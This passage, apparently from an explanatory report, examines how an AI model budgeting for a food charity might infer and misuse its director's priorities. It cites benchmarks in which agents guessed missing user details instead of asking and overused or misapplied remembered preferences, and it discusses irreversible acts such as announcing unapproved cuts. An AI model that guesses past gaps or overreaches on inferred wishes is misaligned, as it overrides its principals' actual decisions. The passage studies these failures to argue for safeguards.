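Asking about a larger swap can show how readily the board trades one program for another. The three boards in the earlier table of elasticities all value one more training place at 1,000 meals, so they would give the same answer about a small swap. Suppose the assistant asks how many extra meals would make up for losing 50 of the 100 training places. Those 50 places cost as much as 50,000 meals. The board with ρ = 0.5 would want about 63,000 extra meals, the one with ρ = 0 about 83,000, and the one with ρ = −1 200,000. The director can't give an exact figure, but even a rough one would help to distinguish the first board from the third. A treasurer who had only copied last year's percentages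 would probably have no answer, which would also be useful to know.

We can measure how much a question is likely to reveal. If the assistant expects the answer "yes" with probability p, and the answer will be reliable, the expected information in bits is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 bit when p is 50 percent and 0.29 bits when p is 95 percent. If the four boards are equally likely, the small swap is worth 1 bit because it cuts the list in half. The question about the extra $50,000 is worth 2 bits if the director gives exact amounts, since each board would answer differently. If the director says only "mostly training", three of the four boards remain possible, and the expected value of a question answered at that level of detail is 0.81 bits. The assistant should therefore ask for amounts, or show the director two draft budgets and ask which is better.

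In *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, Li, Chang and Garcia (2026) trained a small language model to choose questions by this measure. In one task, the model asked a simulated user to compare pairs of films, up to ten times, and then recommended a new film. Training moved its recommendation from about halfway down the user's ranking of unseen films to about a tenth of the way down. Training on the most informative questions worked better than training on random ones. But the model didn't transfer the skill to a type of task it had not seen, so an assistant trained to ask about films may still ask poor questions about budgets.

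All the answers are still about hypothetical money. A director may say that the board would give a gift to training, then watch the board divide it by the usual percentages. If the record contains a similar event, such as the bequest that went mostly to training, the assistant should check the answer against it.

### Deciding whether to ask

An informative question can still be a waste of time. The answer to why the charity started its advocacy program might teach the assistant a lot without affecting where the cut should fall. *Value of Information* (2026) gives a rule for when to ask. A question's value is how much better the assistant expects to do by hearing the answer before choosing than by taking the best option now, and the assistant should ask only if that value outweighs the burden of asking.

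Suppose the assistant thinks the director wants the whole cut to come from food, and is about to send the revised budget to the charity's funders. If it is right, sending the budget gains 20 points. If it is wrong, sending it loses 100, because the charity would have announced a cut it didn't want. Asking costs 5 points of the director's time. If the director says no, the assistant sends nothing, which is worth 0. With p as the chance that the assistant is right, the expected values are:

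- Acting without asking: 20p − 100(1 − p)
- Asking first: 20p − 5
- Doing nothing: 0

| Chance of being right | Act | Ask | Do nothing | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −88 | −3 | 0 | Do nothing |
| 50% | −40 | 5 | 0 | Ask |
| 70% | −16 | 9 | 0 | Ask |
| 97% | 16.4 | 14.4 | 0 | Act |

At 70 percent, acting is worth −16 and asking is worth 9, even though the assistant is probably right. Acting becomes better than asking only above 95 percent, and doing nothing is better than asking below 25 percent. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* applies the same structure to LookOut, a 1990s Microsoft program that offered to schedule meetings mentioned in emails. LookOut did nothing when the probability that the user wanted a meeting was low, asked when it was intermediate, and went ahead when it was high. Users could set the two thresholds.

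The upper threshold depends only on how many points asking uses and how many a mistake loses. Asking uses 5 points and saves the 100 whenever the assistant would have been wrong, so it is worthwhile if the chance of a mistake is above 5/100. The gain from being right doesn't matter here because the assistant gets it whether or not it asks.

The threshold falls if mistakes are easy to correct. Suppose the assistant only sends the director a draft, and a wrong draft takes up 10 points of the director's time. Acting is then better than asking above 50 percent. At 70 percent, sending the draft is worth 11 points and asking first is still worth 9. A draft also works as a question, since the director's corrections show what the assistant got wrong.

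The calculation is reliable only if the assistant's confidence is well calibrated. If it believes it is 97 percent sure but is right only 80 percent of the time, acting is actually worth −4 and asking is worth 11. In the lottery experiment, accuracy was 80 percent when the record and the prompt agreed. So even if the charity's budget matched what its director said, and together they were as reliable as the evidence in that experiment, the assistant should ask before doing anything this hard to undo.

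The director's answer may also be wrong. If the director gives the right answer 90 percent of the time whichever cut would be better, asking at 70 percent confidence is worth 4.6 points instead of 9, which is still better than acting without asking or doing nothing.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents an assistant that makes this comparison before each question. It lists several things the user might want, predicts how each kind of user would answer, and estimates how much the answer would improve its next action. In a simulated kitchen where users had hidden preferences such as non-dairy milk, it satisfied 56 to 59 percent of those preferences. An assistant trained to ask questions in that kitchen satisfied 44 percent and asked about five times as many questions.

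In a separate test with ambiguous questions, methods that tried only to reduce uncertainty were about as accurate as the new method but asked up to 2.8 times as many questions. When users could correct a wrong answer afterward, the new method asked fewer questions and relied more on corrections. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also found that ordinary reasoning models asked for less clarification as they spent more effort reasoning. The models seem to have used the extra effort to improve their answer to one reading of the request. The users in all these tests were simulated, and real directors may be less patient or less clear.

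### Asking too little and too much

Most current assistants ask too few questions. *iPrefBench* has 130 phone tasks in which each missing detail is either in the user's activity log or known only to the user. If someone asks for a table at their usual restaurant, for example, the agent can find the restaurant in the log but has to ask how many people are coming. None of the seven agents tested obtained more than 44.3 percent of the facts that only the user could supply. The best agent, Claude Opus 5, carried out 91.6 percent of the required actions but got everything right in only 47.7 percent of tasks.

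The agents failed in two ways. Sometimes an agent noticed that a detail was missing and guessed it anyway. In its written reasoning, one model often considered asking the user but then decided against it. At other times an agent didn't notice there was a decision to make and accepted whatever dates the app had already filled in. Giving the agents more of the user's history helped them infer habits and avoid needless questions, but it didn't help them notice what was missing from that history.

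Telling agents to look for gaps and ask about them before starting helped a lot, but it also led to more wasted requests. Claude Sonnet 5 found 85 percent of the user-only facts, up from 25.7 percent, and its success rate rose from 39.2 to 53.8 percent. But it asked nearly six times as often, and the share of its requests that obtained a new and necessary fact fell from 60.4 to 42.5 percent, so over half were unnecessary or repeated.

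The charity's assistant could make the second mistake without noticing. If it applies a 5 percent cut to every line of a spreadsheet, it will produce a complete budget, although nobody has decided that the cut should be even. Before drafting, the assistant should list the choices it would otherwise leave to the spreadsheet and check which of them the record can settle. The accounts show whether a grant restricts the food money, so the assistant doesn't need to ask the director about that. They don't show whether the director has promised the campaigner another year, or whether the board would rather lose a training class than a food site.

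The assistant could put those two questions in one message, with a draft that marks which parts are guesses. If the director has time for only one question, the assistant should ask the one whose answer could change the draft most. The question about the campaigner's post probably matters less if the draft already leaves advocacy unchanged, so the assistant should ask about the class and the food site.

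## Acting on inferred priorities without overreaching

The assistant will probably save what it learns from the director's answers. A note such as "the board protects food first" could spare the director the same questions next year. But the assistant may apply the note to decisions it doesn't fit, forget that it began as a guess, or keep using it after the board's priorities have changed.

### How over-inference does harm

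One mistake is to carry a preference into a domain where it doesn't apply. Suppose the director asks the assistant to plan a working week. If the assistant gives food 60 percent of the hours because food gets 60 percent of the money, it will fill the calendar with site visits that the food manager already handles.

People also show different priorities in different relationships. In *Value Faces*, Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2026) analyzed 79 chat logs from 18 people and estimated how strongly each person expressed ten basic values, such as achievement and security, in each relationship. Using only these estimates, a classifier matched new conversations to the right relationship at twice the odds of guessing, which would mean being right 40 percent of the time instead of 25 if there were four relationships to choose from. The differences are modest, but they are a reason not to assume that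 a director who bargains hard with suppliers also wants to bargain hard with staff.

An assistant can also start treating a guess as fact when it reuses it. Suppose the assistant infers from advocacy's 10 percent share of the budget that advocacy matters little to the board, and a month later writes in a grant application that advocacy is a minor part of the charity's mission. The director may not notice the sentence, and the funder can't tell that it came from a guess.

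An assistant that relies on old inferences can hold the principal to priorities they no longer have. If the assistant screens grant opportunities and forwards mainly the ones for food, the charity will win mostly food grants. The next budget will then seem to confirm that the board favors food, even if the board had begun to prefer training and would have applied for training grants had it seen them.

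Records of how people spend money and time contain private facts. A court-ordered deduction on the payroll suggests that an employee is in debt, and weekly hospital appointments in the director's calendar suggest illness, though the director may be driving a parent there. If the board chair asks why the director has moved three advocacy meetings, an assistant that mentions hospital treatment will either disclose a private illness or spread a false claim.

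### What tests of AI assistants have found

Researchers have measured several of these failures in AI assistants that remember things about their users. The tests cover remembered preferences in conversation, not budgets, so they show how assistants tend to misuse an inferred priority but not how often the charity's assistant would.

*How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can tell when a preference is irrelevant. For example, someone who likes music with a strong rhythm may ask for something to fall asleep to. In the paper's benchmark, RPEval, a model receives a request and a remembered preference, and must decide whether to ignore the preference, let it support the answer or let it dominate the answer. When the preference should have been ignored, people were correct 86 percent of the time, DeepSeek-V3 38 percent, GPT-4.1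 28 percent, GPT-5 12 percent and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B 6 percent, although every model had instructions to check whether the preference applied.

Feng and colleagues conclude that irrational personalization grows with a model's capability, perhaps because stronger models attend more to everything in their context. The results for the three larger models fit this trend, but the smallest model did worst of all, so the evidence for it is weak.

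In *OP-Bench*, Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) tested six models, each with no memory of past conversations and with each of four memory systems. They wrote 1,700 questions based on the histories of 20 users. Adding memory lowered scores by 26.2 to 61.1 percent. Part of that drop was unavoidable, because an assistant that knows nothing about a user can't bring up irrelevant facts about them. But memory also made assistants more likely to agree with false statements. GPT-4o-mini's score for resisting them fell from 81 out of 100 to 44 or lower, depending on the memory system.

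Hu and colleagues also found that memory systems that summarized the user tended to do more damage than one that looked up related passages. If the same is true of budgets, a saved summary like "protects food first" is riskier than a link to the minutes of the meeting where the board discussed food. In their study, filtering or compressing the memories helped only partly, and often made the assistants worse at using preferences that did matter.

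*PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) suggests that assistants may face an "over-personalization tax", where the better they get at using what they know about someone, the more they may overuse it. The benchmark covers 200 simulated users, based on more than a million anonymized social media events. It checks whether an assistant brings up an interest too often, mentions something sensitive, adds irrelevant personal details or flatters the user. The tax was not universal, since adding a memory module affected models differently, sometimes in opposite directions.

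Dey, Das and colleagues (2026) report the most useful results for the charity in *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*. They distinguish preferences that are established, uncertain or revised. In their example, a user's taste for savory food is established when she states it, becomes uncertain when she talks about trying out nearby bakeries, and is revised when she reports that she now likes sweet things too. They first showed people 500 such dialogues and asked which kind of reply they preferred. Then they tested eight models on 25,006 turns of conversation with 250 invented users. The table shows how often people and models favored simply acting on the old preference, and how often the models gave a kind of reply that people found acceptable.

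| State of the preference | People who preferred acting on it | Models' replies that mainly acted on it | Models' replies of an acceptable kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established | 90% | 83% | 83% |
| Uncertain | 9% | 59% | 37% |
| Revised | 6% | 52% | 48% |

When a preference was uncertain, people were about equally likely to want the assistant to ask an open question, check whether the preference still held, or offer options without committing to one, but the models mostly acted on the preference anyway.

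Dey and colleagues sorted the bad replies into seven types, including over-personalization, which overuses a known preference, and epistemic overreach, which claims to know more than the evidence supports. The most common error was over-personalization when a preference was established (31 percent), failing to ask when it was uncertain (39 percent), and relying on the old version when the user had revised it (25 percent). An assistant that only learned to mention preferences less often would therefore fix the first problem but not the other two.

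The models were much better at choosing a suitable reply than at writing one. When shown four replies to an uncertain preference, two of them acceptable, they picked an acceptable one 82 percent of the time. When told which kind of reply to write, they wrote it 95 percent of the time. General instructions about when to use each kind did not help consistently, so a developer may do better with a fixed rule, such as always checking an inferred priority before moving money based on it.

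Closed models, which are generally more capable, beat open models by 4 percentage points on established preferences and by 25 on revised ones, which also counts against the idea that more capable models do worse. But even the best model, GPT-5.4, responded acceptably to uncertain preferences only 62 percent of the time, and most of what an assistant can infer from a charity's budget is uncertain.

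### When the assistant's drafts become its evidence

An assistant that drafts the budget also helps create the record it will read next year. Suppose the record shows 60 percent going to food, but the director, who has the board's permission to set the split, now wants 50. The director is busy and the drafts look reasonable, so each year the director moves food only a fifth of the way toward 50 percent before approving the budget. The assistant uses each approved budget as its next draft.

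| Year | Assistant's draft | Approved budget | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 60% | 58% | 2 points |
| Two | 58% | 56.4% | 1.6 points |
| Three | 56.4% | 55.1% | 1.3 points |

With a budget of $1,000,000 a year, the charity spends about $195,000 more on food over the three years than the director wanted. The draft works like the default in a savings plan, except that the assistant sets it. If the assistant based each draft on the average of all past budgets, including six that gave food 60 percent, the approved shares would move even more slowly toward what the director wanted, at 58, 57.8 and 57.6 percent.

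The assistant may also become more confident while it is still wrong. If it judges its accuracy by the size of the director's corrections, it will think it has almost found the right figure by year three, when the correction has shrunk to 1.3 points but food is still 5.1 points too high.

Counting each approval as independent evidence causes the same problem. Suppose the director really wants 50 percent, and the assistant treats each approved budget as a separate reading of that preference, with a typical error of 3 points. After one year, its estimate is 58 percent, give or take 3. After three years, it averages the approvals and gets 56.5 percent, give or take 1.7. The estimate is 1.5 points closer to the director's preference, but the stated uncertainty has shrunk proportionally more. The estimate was 2.7 typical errors from 50 percent after the first year and is 3.8 away after the third,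 so the assistant is now more confident that 50 percent is wrong.

The remedy is to mark which choices the assistant itself proposed. An approved budget of 58 percent then no longer means "the director wants 58 percent". It means "the assistant proposed 60 and the director lowered it", which is evidence that the director wants less than 58. If the assistant knows that the director makes only a fifth of the desired change, it can work out the preferred share from the first correction:

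60 + (58 − 60)/0.2 = 50

The assistant could in principle calculate both the fraction and the director's preferred share from two marked drafts. The correction fell by 0.4 points when the draft fell by 2, so the director must be closing 0.4/2, or a fifth, of the gap. But the result is sensitive to small changes in the approved figures. If the director had approved 56.2 percent in year two instead of 56.4, the calculation would give a fraction of a tenth and a preferred share of 40 percent. The assistant can trust the direction of the corrections more than the exact answer, and three corrections in the same direction are a good reason to ask.

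A better approach is to ask the director for a figure before showing any draft. Last year's budget could still influence the answer, but the assistant's latest proposal could not. Asking even once every few years would give the assistant something to check its estimate against.

Approval is also weak evidence because all of an AI agent's recommendations can match a person's preferences even when the preferences behind them differ, as Kops and Tsakas (2026) prove in *Choice via AI*. Their model involves an agent that may misunderstand which options are available, but the problem also arises in a simpler case. Suppose the assistant ranks food first, training second and advocacy third, while the director ranks food first, advocacy second and training third. If the assistant recommends only the best use for each gift, the director will approve every recommendation while food is an option, and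 will discover the disagreement only when a donor excludes it.

### When a conversation shifts the answer

Asking the director is usually better than guessing, but a conversation with an assistant can change what people say they value. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, ran a preregistered experiment in which 200 American adults wrote advice for people facing real dilemmas. Some participants first discussed the dilemma for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, while the others read a fixed list of considerations generated by the same models. The researchers told the chatbots to help participants think without recommending a decision or promoting any values.

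Participants who had talked with a chatbot then gave more priority to personal concerns, such as achievement, relative to social ones, such as caring for others. The difference from the reading group was 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, depending on the chatbot. This small to medium effect had almost disappeared by the next task, which participants did without AI. Participants' opinions of the chatbot did not predict how much their priorities shifted, so an assistant probably couldn't detect the effect by asking whether the conversation had been helpful.

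The participants were advising strangers, and a director who has run a food charity for years may have firmer views about its budget. Still, if an assistant asks about priorities at the end of a long drafting session and saves the reply as a lasting preference, it could preserve a shift that would have faded by the afternoon. It would be safer to ask before the session or confirm the answer a few days later.

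### Which inferences people accept

People don't object to every inference about themselves. For *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) built a tool that shows people what a language model could infer from their ChatGPT history. For instance, the model might infer from a request for help with a sick-leave email that the user feels pressure to work while ill. Eighteen regular ChatGPT users judged 215 such inferences, and on average they reacted with more curiosity than distress.

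Most participants still found at least one inference uncomfortable. Some inferences were wrong or gave a distorted picture of them. Others were accurate, but participants wanted them hidden or saw no good reason for the system to have them. Some participants wanted to correct or remove an inference, while others accepted that it existed but wanted to limit who could use it. Participants were generally comfortable with the company that ran the chatbot using these inferences, but much less comfortable with advertisers and outside apps using them.

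Eighteen people who agreed to share their chat histories are probably more relaxed about privacy than most, and they were judging inferences about themselves. At the charity, the assistant works for the organization but can also see private facts about its staff. Suppose an employee's payroll record suggests debt. That employee never chose to use the assistant. The assistant can apply the payroll deduction without saving any conclusion about the employee's finances, and it has no reason to mention them in a staffing plan.

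### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI revised its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, on October 29, 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company says that models need to understand people's intentions and values to handle situations their instructions don't cover, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight.

OpenAI's Model Spec has a new section on memories and other context, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). It says a model should not use something it knows about a person merely because it is available. The model should not treat a one-time request as a lasting preference unless the user says so, and it should distinguish what the user said from what it inferred. An inferred preference can never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher authority.

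Under the Spec, models should also consider who will read the result. *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (Loupia, 2026) describes a user who asks ChatGPT to write to her colleagues about changing restaurants. The message must not reveal the pregnancy she mentioned in an earlier conversation, even though it may be the reason for the change. Similarly, the charity's assistant could move the director's meetings around a hospital appointment but should tell the board only that the director is unavailable.

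The Spec tries to avoid both paternalism and excessive literalism. In the passage Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a model that follows instructions only literally is least useful in situations the user didn't foresee, but one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces the user's judgment with its own. Under the Spec, the model should mention what the user may have overlooked and help them reflect, for example before they send an angry email. It must not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

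This seems right for the charity. If the director asks for a large cut to food after a difficult board meeting, the assistant can point out that the board renewed the warehouse lease last year, and then prepare the cut if the director still wants it. It shouldn't quietly make the cut smaller, even if it expects the director to regret it. But Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. A model clearly shouldn't reveal a pregnancy, but it is harder to say how often an assistant may raise the same concern before its reminders become pressure.

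Anthropic published its current constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. *Claude's new constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) describes it as a detailed account of the values and behavior the company wants from Claude, with the reasons behind them, and says the company uses it in training. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the Spec's rules of action. Relying on character leaves more to the model's judgment about when an inferred wish should count. This may work better in unforeseen cases, but it makes it harder for the charity to check whether the assistant has followed the policy.

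Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as these documents describe, so a charity that cares about these limits should put them in its own instructions and check the drafts.

### Safeguards

The assistant should first state its inference together with the main rival explanations. For example, it could write that food has received 60 percent for six years, which could reflect a current preference, an old decision that nobody has revisited, or a compromise between board members. Writing only that "the board values food most" would hide how little the assistant knows. If it can't name any evidence against the rival explanations, it should call the inference a guess. It also shouldn't call a spending pattern a value unless it knows something about the board's reasons.

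Next, it should limit the inference to the kind of decision that produced it. Feng and colleagues propose considering how a person would have worded the request if they had wanted the preference to apply. Someone who wanted rhythmic music at bedtime would probably have said so, because that is unusual. Similarly, a director who wanted the calendar to follow the budget shares would probably have mentioned the budget. Adding this reasoning raised the models' accuracy by about 35 percent and fixed nearly 80 percent of the bad replies that the researchers had collected from a commercial assistant.

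An inference also needs an expiry date or an event that ends it. *PersonaMem-v3* treats an interest in a hobby as potentially lasting, and one tied to a trip or a purchase as likely to lapse afterward. It counts an explicit action such as a "like" as 1 point and an implicit one such as a long view as half a point. A lasting preference requires 20 points from explicit actions or 50 from implicit ones, while a short-term interest requires only 3. Those thresholds suit social media, where each user produced more than 4,000 events in a month. Six annual budgets provide far too little evidence to meet them, so the charity's assistant should let most of its inferences lapse quickly and rely on explicit statements for anything lasting.

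The assistant could keep a short list like this one:

| Entry | Where it came from | What it applies to | When it lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut $50,000 in total | The director's instruction | Next year's budget | When the board approves that budget |
| The board wants a large food program | Inferred from the lease renewal | The size of the food program, not the director's time | When the lease next comes up for renewal |
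| Another dollar may do more in training than in food | Inferred from a bequest three years ago | Small changes to the budget | When costs or board members change |
| Food gets 58 percent | Proposed by the assistant at 60, lowered by the director | That year's budget only | At the end of that year |

When an entry lapses, the assistant can ask about it instead of forgetting it, for example, "Do you still want to keep the larger warehouse?" In the study by Dey and colleagues, people did not want an assistant to question preferences that were already clear, so the assistant shouldn't ask about every entry each time it opens the budget.

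The director should be able to see the list and correct it, with each entry linked to the evidence behind it. Monteiro and colleagues' tool does this by tracing every inference to the messages that produced it. The director also needs a way to restrict an accurate inference without deleting it, for example by limiting its use to the finance team. The assistant usually shouldn't create entries about someone's health or debts, and any it does create should be visible only to people who already have a right to the underlying record.

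Showing people an inference can influence them too. Some participants in the *Value Faces* study revised their view of themselves after seeing their profiles. They may have learned something true or just trusted the chart. To reduce this risk, the assistant can ask for the director's view before showing its inference, along with the evidence that doesn't fit.

Last, the harder an action is to reverse, the more confident the assistant should be before taking it. It can put a rough guess into a private draft, because the director can delete it in a few seconds. It needs better evidence before sending figures to the whole board, whose members may start to plan around them, and by the earlier calculation it should be nearly certain before announcing a cut to funders. It should end the campaigner's contract only on an explicit instruction from someone with the authority to give one, however confident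 it is. KIberblick describes a similar rule in the Model Spec, where an agent that pays bills automatically must stop and ask if the recipient's bank details have changed.

Waiting can also have consequences that are hard to reverse. Suppose a funder wants the revised budget by midnight and the director is on a plane. Sending nothing could lose the grant, and sending the assistant's best guess could commit the charity to a cut that nobody approved. The assistant could ask the funder for an extension. If it already has permission to submit documents, it could instead send the last approved budget with a note that the charity will revise the total. That would keep the application under consideration and let the director choose what to cut.
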